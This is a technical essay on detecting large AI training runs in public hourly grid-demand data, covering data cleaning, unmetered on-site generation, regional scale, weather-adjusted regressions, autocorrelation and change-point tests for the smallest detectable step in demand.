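Most people who clean this data want a complete and believable series for a grid model. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) needed one for *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study of how much new demand the existing grid could take if the new customers agreed to cut their use at critical hours. The study covers nine years of data from the 22 balancing authorities that serve about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. Its appendix describes the three stages of cleaning.

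1. Norris and colleagues made the date formats uniform and gave each area its usual abbreviation. Where the data had an "adjusted demand" value for an hour they took it, and otherwise they took the reported demand. They kept a log of which one they had used.
2. They filled missing and zero values by drawing a straight line between the hours on either side. They replaced implausibly low values with the nearest good value from the same area and period, corrected sudden spikes from nearby data, and replaced known false peaks with averages of the adjacent periods.
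3. They calculated seasonal and annual peaks, load factors and other summary figures, looked for surprises, and compared the highest peaks with the forecasts that operators file with federal regulators. They also saved logs of the corrections.

This suits the study, which measures how far demand lies below its seasonal peak in each hour. One false peak could spoil the result, so the final check concentrates on peaks. That check would not catch the errors that matter for detecting a training run. In an area that peaks at 30,000 MW, a false step of 200 MW raises the peak by 0.7 percent, which nobody would notice when comparing the peak with a forecast.

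Linear interpolation is fine for a gap of an hour or two. Across a gap from six in the evening to six in the morning, it misses the evening peak and the nighttime low, and the result depends on which two hours are at the ends. Mixing adjusted and reported values can also distort the cleaned series. If the adjusted values begin on a certain date and differ from the reported ones, the series has a step on that date. The step can be traced in the log, which is a good reason to keep one.

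Ruggles and colleagues used a more elaborate method, in which eight filters flag suspicious values and a statistical model then fills the gaps. One filter flags negative values and zeros. Another flags the third and later hours of any run of identical values, and these hours made up 3,861 of the roughly 9,000 reported values that the screening rejected. Other filters compare each hour with the hours around it. One of them calculates an expected value from the median of the surrounding 48 hours and the usual daily cycle, and flags hours that differ too much from it.

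That last filter could wrongly flag the start of a training run as an error. If a 200 MW run starts in an area that averages 700 MW, demand in the first hours may be far above a median that partly reflects the days before. Once the window contains only hours after the start, the median reflects the new level, and the filter treats it as normal. The filter might therefore remove some hours around the start but leave the plateau, so the analyst would still find the run but be less certain of its start date.

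The filling step can do more damage. The model of Ruggles and colleagues predicts a missing hour from the hours just before and after it, from demand in all the other areas at that moment, and from the area's own average for that time of day and year, which is calculated from 60 values spread over all four years. If the missing hour comes after a new data center opens, most of those values may come from before the opening, so the average pulls the estimate toward the old level. In a short gap, the adjacent hours mostly correct for this. In a gap of several weeks, most missing hours have no recorded hours nearby, and the filled values could hide much of the jump in demand.

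Filled values are also fairly imprecise. When Ruggles and colleagues hid good data and used the model to restore it, the average error was 3.5 percent, ranging from 1.3 to 11 percent between areas. Catalyst Cooperative's *Timeseries Imputation* describes a newer method that uses the same filters but fills the gaps differently. Its typical error is 2 to 3 percent for balancing authorities and 1 percent for sub-regions. In an area that averages 18,000 MW, an error of 2 to 3 percent is 360 to 540 MW, which is more than the load of a 200 MW training run.

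For detecting a step, it is usually better to leave the gaps empty. A model that estimates demand from weather and time of day doesn't need every hour, and neither does a comparison of average demand before and after a date, provided that the missing hours aren't all from one part of the day. Catalyst Cooperative's *out_eia930__hourly_subregion_demand* table lists the reported value next to the filled one, with a code for why the original looked suspicious, so an analyst can run the test with and without the flagged hours. If a step appears in only one version, the cleaning probably produced or removed it.

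### Power that never crosses a public meter

Even a clean series misses some data centers, because balancing authorities calculate demand starting from net generation. According to EIA, its hourly monitor captures only power plants that a balancing authority manages or whose operations it can see. If a data center runs on turbines that the balancing authority can't see, their output is missing from net generation and the matching consumption is missing from demand, even though EIA's rule is to count all consumption inside an area's boundary, whoever supplies it.

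How a site that draws a steady 300 MW appears in the public series depends on where its power comes from and who measures it.

| Supply | Amount in public demand |
|---|---|
| All 300 MW from the grid | 300 MW |
| 100 MW from the grid, 200 MW from on-site turbines that the balancing authority meters | 300 MW |
| 100 MW from the grid, 200 MW from on-site turbines that it doesn't meter | 100 MW |
| No grid connection | 0 MW |

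EIA expects sub-region demand to add up as nearly as possible to the balancing authority's total, so consumption missing from the total should also be missing from the sub-regions. Using a smaller zone makes the grid-supplied part of a site's demand easier to see but does not add the missing consumption.

A data center can also sit next to a large power plant and take its electricity before the plant's output reaches the grid's meter. The plant then appears to produce less, other plants produce more to make up the difference, and reported demand doesn't change. The data center might still be detectable in EIA-930's figures for generation by energy source. If a nuclear plant that had always run at full power began sending 300 MW less to the grid, the area's nuclear generation would show a lasting drop. Before attributing the drop to a data center, the analyst would have to rule out maintenance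 and a permanent reduction in the plant's output.

xAI's site in the Memphis area, which is in TVA's territory, shows how much can be missing. TVA's published demand includes the one data center there that draws firm power from the grid. It probably excludes the two that run on xAI's own gas plant, unless TVA or a neighboring balancing authority meters that plant, so a run confined to those two might not appear at all.

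The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, is an intermediate case because it has both a grid connection and gas turbines. Its developer, Crusoe, planned about 360 MW of turbines. If the campus draws three quarters of the 824 MW that Epoch AI attributes to it, its average is about 620 MW. ERCOT's figures would include all of that if it came from the grid, but only about 260 MW if the turbines ran at full power and ERCOT didn't count their output. Reported demand could thus change by 360 MW when the operator turned the turbines on or off, even if the chips' workload stayed the same.

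A switch of this kind could easily cause a false alarm. A data center might open on its own turbines because the utility can't connect it for another year. When the connection arrives and the operator moves the load to the grid, demand in the public data rises sharply and stays up. An analyst would see what looks like the start of a training run, perhaps a year after training began.

When data centers switch to backup generators, their demand on the grid falls abruptly for a short time, but the computing may continue because the generators are there to keep the computers running. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, reports that 60 data centers switched to on-site generators in the Virginia event of July 2024, and that ERCOT has seen a drop in demand of similar size.

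### How large the regions are

The choice of region matters even for a site that takes all its power from the grid. The table below compares five areas. Grant County, in central Washington, has a cluster of data centers around Quincy, and its public utility is a balancing authority with its own series. The West zone is the ERCOT weather zone that contains Abilene. The averages are rounded estimates of recent demand, not calculations from the published hours, and the smaller ones could be off by a quarter or more. Before relying on one, an analyst should average the latest year of the published series.

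| Area | Rough average demand | 100 MW as a share | 1,000 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 55,000 MW | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| TVA | 18,000 MW | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| PJM's Dominion zone | 14,000 MW | 0.7% | 7% |
| ERCOT's West zone | 2,000 MW | 5% | 50% |
| Grant County, Washington | 700 MW | 14% | 143% |

The 200 MW run from the previous section would be about 0.4 percent of demand in ERCOT as a whole and 10 percent in the West zone. The zone is therefore the better place to look, and the longer ERCOT archive covers it too. For Memphis, TVA publishes only its total demand, of which the same run would be about 1 percent. In Grant County, 1,000 MW would more than double the area's demand, and a utility would need years of preparation to supply it, which people would notice long before any chips arrived.

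Training runs are harder to detect in the Dominion zone than its size suggests, because it has so many data centers, and adds new ones so often, that a 200 MW step in demand could have many causes. A step also stands out more when weather and growth leave less of an area's demand unexplained, so a large area with predictable demand can be easier to work with than a small, erratic one.

### Separate figures for data centers

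Much of this effort would be unnecessary if someone published data centers' electricity use separately. Operators can clearly calculate such figures, since the ERCOT slides that put the highest observed draw of Texas data centers at 1,397 MW must rest on measurements of individual customers. But an outsider can't tell from a single maximum when demand changed, and would need the hourly series behind it.

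Companies publish little electricity data themselves. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data center operators that found only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of their business. A company such as Amazon can combine its data centers with its warehouses and grocery stores in one annual figure. A developer applying for a grid connection tells the utility the most power the site will need, which gives little indication of how much it will draw from day to day.

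Pressure for better data has come mainly from concern about grid reliability. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets conditions for connecting new customers of 75 MW or more and requires them to disclose their on-site backup generation. On 4 May 2026 NERC, the grid reliability body, issued a highest-level alert about data centers. The first action it urged was for grid companies to collect detailed information on computing loads and build it into their connection requirements. Both measures give information to utilities and grid operators, but neither requires anyone to publish a site's hourly demand.

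Maksimov goes further in a June 2026 paper published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asking Congress to have EIA set up mandatory, standardized reporting of data centers' electricity use. Operators would report separately on computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and would divide their AI work into training and inference. Maksimov also wants federal regulators to place large loads under NERC's reliability standards, so that developers would have to give grid operators real-time consumption profiles and the technical data needed to simulate the loads' behavior. Maksimov cites the 1973 oil embargo as a precedent. The government found then that it lacked credible energy statistics because it relied on voluntary industry reports, and Congress responded with the legislation that led to EIA.

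The split between training and inference is the most useful part here because it would show directly whether a data center was training. If EIA asked for total consumption instead of grid purchases, the reports would also include the output of on-site turbines, filling the largest gap in the present data.

How much outsiders would gain depends on details that EIA would have to settle. A 200 MW run that lasts 60 days uses 288,000 MWh. That would be a large amount in an annual report's training total, but readers couldn't tell whether it came from one long run or several short ones, or when they took place. An analyst would still need the hourly series to date a run, and could then check the size of the step in demand against the annual total. Companies would also classify their own work, and the line between training and inference isn't always clear, as when a developer uses a finished model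 to produce data for the next one.

Confidentiality could limit the reports further. Under an existing EIA-930 rule, where an area has three or fewer generators of one type and a tariff or other agreement protects their data, the balancing authority reports their output under "other". If EIA applied a similar rule to data centers, it would hide the figures in places where one company's site dominates, such as a rural county with a single campus.

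## Removing weather, calendar and growth

Even in a well-chosen series, an analyst can't see a 200 MW run in a chart of raw demand. Hourly demand in ERCOT averaged 50,218 MW between spring and autumn of 2022, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 11,168 MW. A 200 MW run is less than 2 percent of that standard deviation.

Much of the variation in electricity demand follows the weather. In *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, Majumder, Xie and Aravena (2024) found a correlation between daytime ERCOT demand and average Texas temperature of 0.78 outside summer and 0.89 in summer. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with temperature accounts for 61 percent of the variation in daytime demand outside summer and 79 percent in summer. Demand also varies with the hour, the weekday,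 holidays and economic growth.

An analyst therefore estimates what demand would have been without the run and subtracts that estimate from the demand the operator reported. The difference is called the residual.

### Estimating expected demand

The usual tool is a regression, a formula whose coefficients a computer chooses to fit past demand as closely as possible. For one area, it might be

demand = calendar + h × H + c × C + trend + residual,

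where H and C measure how cold and how hot it is, and h and c are the extra megawatts that people use for each degree.

Demand rises in both cold and hot weather, so one straight line in temperature won't fit a whole year. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) uses two lines, one for heating and one for cooling. The heating degrees, H, are the number of degrees by which the temperature falls below 15.5 °C (60 °F), and the cooling degrees, C, are the number by which it rises above 18.5 °C (65 °F). Each is zero otherwise. Between the two thresholds, people need little heating or cooling. The paper estimates the slopes h and c separately for each hour of the day, since a hot afternoon with the offices open takes more power than an equally hot night. The main alternative is a smooth curve in temperature, such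 as the polynomial in the standard benchmark regression, as given in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024).

Buildings warm and cool slowly, so demand also depends on the temperature several hours ago. Nikseresht replaces H and C with weighted averages of their current and past values. In his worked example, half the weight falls on the current hour and almost 20 percent on values from more than seven hours earlier. Ordinary exponential smoothing, with the same weight on the current hour, would put only 0.4 percent that far back. A simpler approach is to add past temperatures as separate terms. The tests in *HOPS* (2025), a paper on forecasting with polynomials, allowed up to 24 hourly lags and seven daily averages. Without terms like these, the third day of a heat wave leaves a positive residual that looks like new demand.

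The calendar part has one coefficient for each of the 168 hours of the week, so 8 a.m. on a Monday can differ from 8 a.m. on a Sunday. Nikseresht adds holiday terms for each hour and smooth yearly waves for seasonal habits that temperature doesn't explain. Both his model and the benchmark use a straight line in time for the trend.

The weather data can be simple. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) models each of its eight weather zones separately, using two or three weather stations per zone. PJM, which covers a much larger territory, uses more than 30 stations and includes humidity and wind speed (Mooney, *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). Models are commonly fitted to two years of hourly records. The benchmark regressions in *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016), a paper from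 a forecasting competition, used the most recent 24 months.

Suppose the regression describes a zone that averages 2,000 MW. For 4 a.m. on a Tuesday in May, the calendar part is 1,800 MW. The temperature is 22 °C, or 3.5 cooling degrees, which adds 70 MW at 20 MW per degree. The trend adds another 50 MW, so expected demand is 1,920 MW. If the operator reported 2,110 MW, the residual is 190 MW.

A single residual means little, because it includes everything the regression leaves out, such as factory shutdowns, unusual humidity and reporting errors. A new 200 MW load would raise the average residual from about zero to about 200 MW, day and night, and keep it there.

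### The trend problem

Some growth in demand has nothing to do with data centers, so the regression needs a trend. But the trend can also fit the step in demand that the analyst is looking for.

A flexible trend might average demand, after the weather and calendar parts are removed, over the 15 days on either side of each hour. If a 200 MW run starts on 1 June, this average begins to climb in mid-May, reaches 100 MW on 1 June and 200 MW in mid-June. Subtracting it leaves a residual that dips to −100 MW just before the run starts, jumps to +100 MW at the start and then slides back to zero. By mid-June the residual contains no trace of the run, even if the run lasts until September. Majumder and colleagues removed growth from the mines' own demand similarly, dividing it by a rolling measure of its daily peak. This was sensible for studying how miners respond to prices from hour to hour, but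 it would remove a lasting step in demand.

A linear trend can absorb most of a step in demand. Suppose the 200 MW step falls exactly in the middle of a two-year record, demand is otherwise flat, and the regression has no term for a step. The best-fitting line then rises by 300 MW over the two years, and the average residual is only 50 MW higher in the second year than in the first. The trend has absorbed the other 150 MW, three quarters of the step.

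The analyst could prevent this by fitting the line only to data from before the suspected start and extending it forward, but that assumes growth continues at the old rate. If growth in ERCOT's demand of about 55,000 MW rose from 2 to 5 percent a year, demand would be about 825 MW above the extended line after six months. The residual would average about 410 MW over those six months, twice the size of the run, even if no single large customer had arrived. A plot of weekly averages would show a ramp rather than a step, but weather noise could easily make the two hard to tell apart.

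It is better to estimate the trend and the step together. Nikseresht fits one straight line to the whole record and adds a separate shift in level for each period after a suspected break. A step in the middle of a record resembles a rising line, so including the line doubles the uncertainty in the step's estimated height if the errors are independent. A longer record reduces this uncertainty, but growth is less likely to follow one straight line for five years than for two.

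The regression also lets heating and cooling sensitivity change at each break, which helps distinguish ordinary growth from a data center. New homes add the most demand in hot and cold weather, while a data center adds nearly the same amount in any weather, apart from some extra cooling on hot days. If most of a change is in the cooling coefficient, the cause is probably more air conditioning.

Economic data can also replace the trend line for growth. According to Mooney, PJM's long-term forecast uses industrial output, personal income and the number of households. None of these is likely to jump when a data center connects, so they won't absorb the resulting step in demand. But they follow electricity demand only loosely, and any growth they miss ends up in the residual.

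### Three alternatives to a full regression

#### Overnight hours

The simplest shortcut is to use only nighttime data. Majumder and colleagues used the hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. to see how temperature affected the mines' demand, because the link between temperature and prices obscured the effect during the day. Nighttime data also makes a training run easier to detect. Offices are closed, rooftop solar panels produce nothing, and air conditioners work less, so demand is steadier and a constant 200 MW load is a larger share of it.

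Using only night hours doesn't remove the effect of weather. Electric heating can push demand up sharply on cold nights, and Texas evenings stay warm well beyond summer. Growth in overnight electric car charging also raises demand in these hours. The biggest drawback is losing the comparison between day and night, which helps to distinguish a constant load from other kinds of growth. It therefore makes more sense to fit the regression to all hours and use the night as a check.

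#### A control region

An analyst can also subtract the demand of a neighboring area with the same weather, holidays and economy. If there are several neighbors, the analyst can subtract the weighted mix of their demand that best matched the area's demand before the suspected start of the training run. Economists call this mix a synthetic control. Either method can remove influences left out of the regression, such as a televised football final or a week of thick cloud.

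How well it works depends on how closely the areas move together. Suppose two areas of similar size have residuals with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between them. The difference between the residuals has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If demand in an area and its neighbor has the same noise level σ and a correlation of 0.8, subtracting the neighbor leaves noise of 0.63σ, a reduction of over a third. At a correlation of 0.5 subtraction makes no difference, and at 0.3 it adds 18 percent. Fitting the neighbor's weight to past data avoids adding this noise, but with many neighbors and a short record, the fitted mix can match the area by chance and stop matching later.

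Neighboring areas used as controls may also have data centers. If the analyst subtracts half of a neighbor's demand and a 200 MW site opens there, the area under study seems to lose 100 MW. If a developer splits a run equally between the two areas, subtracting all of the neighbor's demand cancels the run. An accounting change that moves customers from one area to the other causes the opposite error, because their demand counts twice in the difference. A good control therefore has similar weather and few large new customers, and such areas are increasingly hard to find near where developers build.

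#### The operator's forecast error

EIA-930 includes each balancing authority's day-ahead forecast, so an analyst could skip the regression and subtract the forecast from actual demand. The forecasters have already accounted for the weather and the calendar, often with better data than an outsider has.

Once forecasters learn about a new load, they include it in the forecast, and it stops showing up as forecast error. Part of this adjustment is automatic. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow et al., 2025) describes a day-ahead model for MISO that uses the previous 15 days of demand as an input. If a forecast simply averaged those 15 days, a 200 MW run would cause an error of 200 MW on the first day, about 100 MW after a week and none after 15 days. A real model gives more weight to the latest days and would probably adjust sooner. The paper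 adds that control-room staff adjust forecasts by hand when they have information the model lacks.

The 2020 pandemic, which changed demand far more than any training run, is a useful precedent. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that New York's forecast errors returned to normal after the initial disturbance, but Florida's did not. By July 2020, with the pandemic still far from over, the forecasts examined in *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) were more accurate than in July 2019.

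Forecasters also receive information about large customers directly. Utilities give PJM the past demand of the data centers they serve (PJM, 2026). ERCOT's long-term forecast has a separate component for cryptocurrency mines and uses figures from the companies that run the transmission lines (Lamb and Morris, 2025). PJM's forecast of the July 2025 peak for large loads in the Dominion zone, mostly data centers, was still wrong by almost 600 MW. That is about three times the size of a 200 MW run, but the forecast was made months ahead, and a day-ahead forecaster could have corrected most of the error using the previous weeks' figures.

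Forecasts can also be biased for years. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) found that German operators' day-ahead forecasts from 2016 to 2019 were too low by 881 MW on average, by amounts that varied with the hour and the weekday. A sudden change in the error may therefore be a sign of a new customer, but an average error above zero is not. The day-ahead error is most useful for dating the start of a new load to within a day or two, before the forecast adjusts.

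### How large the errors are

Forecast errors also give a rough idea of how much noise remains after weather, calendar and growth are carefully removed. *System Operations Report*, a monthly presentation by PJM staff, puts the average day-ahead error for July 2026 at 1.60 percent over all hours (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026). From January to July, the monthly average was highest in February, at 1.76 percent (Smith and Kimmel, March edition), and lowest in May, at 1.34 percent (Smith and Kimmel, June edition). PJM's demand averages about 90,000 MW, so an error of 1.6 percent is about 1,440 MW, or seven times a 200 MW run.

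Percentage errors are larger for smaller areas. Triebe and colleagues tested their model on 37 utility areas in MISO, which average very roughly 2,000 MW each, and its average error was 4.21 percent, or 78 MW. Using the demand from 48 hours earlier as the forecast gave an average error of 9.46 percent.

The open-source model tell predicts US electricity demand using a separate model for each of 54 balancing authorities, trained on EIA-930 data from 2016 to 2018 and tested on 2019. According to its *User Guide*, the error was below 10 percent for 45 of the balancing authorities and below 5 percent for nine of the ten largest. Seven of the ten highest errors were in areas with average demand below 1,700 MW.

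| Area | Average demand | Average hourly error | Error in MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | about 90,000 MW | 1.6% | about 1,440 MW |
| MISO utility area | about 2,000 MW | 4.21% | 78 MW |
| Small balancing authority (illustration) | 700 MW | 10% | 70 MW |

As areas get smaller, the relative error grows but the error in megawatts falls. A 200 MW run is about two and a half times the typical hourly error in a MISO utility area, but about a seventh of the typical error in PJM. Once an area is below about 2,000 MW, choosing a smaller one seems to help only slightly.

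This fits only partly with research on groups of customers. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, built random groups from the meter records of over 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility, and forecast each group's demand. They describe the error for a group with average demand W as

error = √(a/W^p + b),

where a, b and p are constants. The term with W shrinks as the group grows, because individual households' habits cancel out. The constant b doesn't shrink, since it represents errors that all the customers share. With their simplest model, forecasting one hour ahead, the error stopped improving much once a group averaged about 2.2 MW. For a full day ahead, *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014) found that the error leveled off at 6.47 percent, at a size of only about 100 homes.

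Under this law, a balancing authority of 700 MW should be as predictable, in relative terms, as one of 70,000 MW. The results from tell suggest that smaller areas are less predictable, probably because real areas are not random groups of homes and small businesses. In a small area, one paper mill that changes its shifts can move total demand by several percent. A large region also spans several weather systems, so temperature forecast errors in different places may offset each other.

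These figures only approximate the noise that an outsider will face. The day-ahead errors include mistakes in the weather forecast, which an analyst looking back can avoid by using recorded temperatures. ERCOT separates weather error from model error by rerunning its forecast models with the actual weather, which its *Load Forecast* page calls a backcast, and publishes the average error for each month. A forecaster can also use last week's demand, but if an analyst did the same, the estimate of normal demand would come to include the step they are looking for. The tests of tell are closer to the analyst's position because they use reconstructed weather and no recent demand. However, tell's inputs include no growth term, so its error includes any growth after the years it was trained on.

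### How long the errors last

Averaging over many hours reduces the noise, but much less when one day's error resembles the next. In July 2026, PJM's forecast of the daily peak was off by more than 3 percent on seven days, including two pairs of consecutive days. Smoker and Kimmel attribute the errors of 15 and 16 July to cool, smoky weather and those of 21 and 22 July to temperatures above the forecast. Using recorded temperatures would remove much of the heat error from an analyst's residual, but a regression without a smoke term would still not account for the drop in demand caused by smoke.

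Nikseresht describes three kinds of persistence in the errors of day-ahead forecasts for New England and PJM. Errors in neighboring hours are similar, errors at the same hour repeat on later days, and the daily average error drifts. He models them with long memory, meaning that the correlation between errors falls very slowly as the time between them grows. The table compares this with errors whose correlation halves every day. Both columns start from a correlation of 0.5 at one day. The long-memory column uses a typical shape chosen for illustration, not his estimates.

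| Gap between errors | Correlation halves every day | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 days | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 days | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 8 days | 0.004 | 0.22 |

If the residuals have long memory, they can stay above zero for weeks without any new customer, just as they would during a modest training run. Nikseresht proves that a common statistical criterion for choosing the number of breaks will almost certainly find false breaks in a long enough record if it ignores long memory.

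Persistence in forecast errors matters even within a single day. One study used these errors to size the energy reserve of a pumped-storage plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill and has to cover the day's accumulated forecast error. Reserves sized without accounting for correlations between hours exceeded the plant's storage limit on 36.7 percent of days in New England and 57.5 percent in PJM. Accounting for those correlations reduced the figures to 4.1 and 8.5 percent.

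A real step also makes errors look persistent. In a record that contains a 200 MW step, residuals are about 200 MW higher after the step than before it, and a persistence calculation over the whole record counts this shift as long memory. The estimated noise is then too large, and the step seems less unusual than it is. Measuring persistence only on data from before the suspected start avoids this, if those data cover the same seasons and contain no steps of their own.

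## Testing for a change, and the smallest run that would show

A rise in the average residual from zero in spring to 150 MW in summer could come from a new data center or from the slow drift that residuals show anyway. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to work out how large a rise drift alone would be unlikely to produce.

Averaging each day's 24 hourly residuals into one daily residual makes a training run easier to detect. A run raises all 24 by about the same amount, so averaging preserves the increase, while errors that are positive in the morning and negative in the evening partly cancel.

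### Testing a date from outside the data

If a developer says that it began training on 1 June, the analyst can average the residuals over the 60 days before that date and the 60 days after it, and subtract one average from the other. The result is an estimate of the step. Even without a run it would rarely be exactly zero, so the analyst compares it with its standard error, the typical size of the difference that noise alone would produce. If each day's error were independent of the day before, the standard error would be

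σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily residuals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of days before and after the date.

But errors persist from day to day. In the simplest model of persistence, called AR(1), each day's error is a fraction φ of the previous day's error plus a fresh random amount, and φ is also the correlation between one day's residual and the next. To see how this affects the standard error, subtract φ times yesterday's residual from today's. The only noise left is the fresh random amount, which is independent from day to day and has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − φ²). The step shrinks too. If φ is 0.7 and a run adds 200 MW on both days, the subtraction leaves 200 − 140 = 60 MW, which is the step multiplied by (1 − φ). Dividing the remaining noise by (1 − φ) puts it back on the scale of the original step, and σ√(1 − φ²)/(1 − φ) simplifies to σ√((1 +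 φ)/(1 − φ)). The standard error is therefore

σ × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

At φ = 0.7, persistence makes the standard error 2.38 times as large, so 60 days of such data give about as much information as 11 independent days.

Engineers who measure energy savings in buildings use the same correction but disagree about how well it works. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* (2017), a study for the Bonneville Power Administration, found signs that it overstates the effect of persistence in daily data. *Evaluation of methods to assess the uncertainty in estimated energy savings* found instead that the standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty. The second result probably deserves more weight here because it comes from 69 real commercial buildings, while three of SBW Consulting's four data sets were synthetic.

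Leaving the correction out is a much worse mistake. According to *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026), persistence doesn't bias a regression's coefficients, but it makes the usual estimate of their variance wrong. *Assessing the Shortfall Risk of GB Electricity Grid* (2026) found this in a regression of British daily peak demand. The regression had an adjusted R² of 0.97, but high residuals still tended to follow high residuals from the day before, so the standard errors were too small.

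Analysts usually report a change when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which gives a 5 percent false alarm rate. If the autocorrelation φ is 0.7 and the analyst ignores it, the false alarm rate is about 41 percent.

### Searching for an unknown date

If the date of the change is unknown, the analyst has to test every possible date. The standard method uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) describes the method for a record of n days.

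1. Add up the residuals from the first day onward and store the running total for each day. The average of any stretch of days then takes one subtraction and one division.
2. For each possible date t, calculate the average residual up to t and the average after it, and take the size of the difference.
3. Multiply that difference by √(t(n − t)/n). A three-day average is much noisier than a 60-day one, and this puts all the dates on the same scale.
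4. Find the date with the largest result.
5. Compare that result with a threshold. If it is higher, report a change on that date, with the difference between the two averages as its size.

The threshold has to be higher than for a single known date, because the largest of many noisy numbers is usually large even when there is no step change. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz recommend finding the threshold by simulation. The analyst generates thousands of series that contain no step change, runs the first four steps of the procedure on each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5 percent of the results exceed. A standard mathematical approximation gave thresholds about twice as high as they needed to be.

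Persistence causes false alarms here too. Multiplying the CUSUM threshold by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) kept them at or below 5 percent in Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations, though they warn that the test probably loses some of its ability to find real changes. Another remedy is to remove the persistence before searching. *A robust approach for estimating change-points* (Chakar, Lebarbier and colleagues, 2014) estimates φ in a way that steps in the record don't badly distort. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) describes a version in which the analyst then subtracts φ times the previous day's value and searches what remains.

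After that subtraction, the full 200 MW of a 200 MW run remains on its first day, because the previous day's residual doesn't yet include the run. From the second day on, only 60 MW remains. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses this pattern. With 60 days on each side of a known date and φ = 0.7, using the pattern would reduce the standard error by roughly a tenth, but only if the run reaches full power overnight.

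Fan and colleagues designed their test for data that arrive continuously, so it would suit daily checks of grid data. They estimate φ and σ from an early stretch without a change, then set the threshold by simulation to limit the chance of any false alarm over a chosen number of readings. For a region in Texas or Virginia, it may be hard to find a recent stretch without a new data center.

False alarms cluster near the beginning and end of a record, where one of the two averages covers only a few days. Unusually large errors make this worse, and demand residuals don't always follow the normal distribution that the test assumes. A run that started last week falls in this unreliable part of the record. Requiring at least a few weeks of data on each side of any reported date lowers the threshold and removes many false alarms, but delays the detection of new runs.

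Collecting more data helps confirm that a change took place but does little to date it. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that how accurately a change can be dated depends mainly on its size, because the days next to the change contain most of the information about when it happened.

### The smallest detectable change

The smallest detectable change is the smallest true step that the test would find with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. *Power calculations*, a guide from the poverty research center J-PAL, defines it this way, and economists use the same idea to decide how many people to enroll in field experiments.

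The estimated step varies around the true one by about one standard error. To count as a change, the estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true step is exactly that size, about half of the estimates will fall short. For 80 percent of them to pass, the true step has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which makes 2.8 in all. Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same multiplier for comparing the averages of two groups. With persistence included, the formula is

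smallest detectable change = 2.8 × σ × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

In an illustrative case, a region averages 10,000 MW, σ is 2 percent of demand (200 MW), φ is 0.7, and there are 60 days on each side. The persistence factor is 2.38 and the last square root is 0.183, so the standard error is about 87 MW and the smallest detectable change is about 243 MW.

The 2 percent is plausible. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) reports that the half-hourly residuals of a model of French demand had a standard deviation of 1.6 GW in 2018 and 2019. That is about 3 percent of average demand, which was roughly 54 GW, and averaging the residuals over a day should lower the percentage somewhat. The correlation between the French residuals also fell slowly as the time between them grew, so a high φ is realistic, and the result is very sensitive to φ.

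| φ | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 102 MW |
| 0.5 | 177 MW |
| 0.7 | 243 MW |
| 0.9 | 446 MW |

An analyst should therefore estimate φ from the region's own residuals before making any claim about what the test could find.

The chance of detecting a run rises gradually with its size. In this example, the test would find a 200 MW run 63 percent of the time and a 100 MW run 21 percent of the time. When it did find the 100 MW run, it would overstate its size, because only estimates above 170 MW count as a change. In Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations of the CUSUM search, the test overestimated the size of a change by 62 percent on average when it had about a 50 percent chance of finding it, and by less than 8 percent when the chance was above 97 percent. A barely detectable step is therefore likely to look too big when matched to a particular data center's megawatts.

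If σ stays at 2 percent of demand, the limit is proportional to the region's demand, at about 24 MW in a region of 1,000 MW and about 2,430 MW in one of 100,000 MW. Small regions are usually less predictable, though. If σ were 5 percent in the 1,000 MW region, the limit would be about 61 MW.

### Why hourly data add little

Hourly data have 24 times as many observations as daily data, which would make the test almost five times as sensitive if the errors were independent.

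Suppose the hourly residuals also have a standard deviation of 200 MW. If the correlation falls by a constant factor each hour, a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next corresponds to about 0.985 from one hour to the next. With 1,440 hours on each side, the formula gives a standard error of 86.5 MW, compared with 86.9 MW for the daily data. The extra observations barely reduce the standard error because each hour's error is nearly the same as the one before.

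An analyst who treated those hours as independent would calculate a standard error of about 7.5 MW and claim to detect runs as small as 21 MW. Even the corrected formula ignores errors that repeat at the same hour on later days. SBW Consulting advises against using that formula on hourly data, and the study of 69 buildings found that hourly models understated uncertainty more than daily models did.

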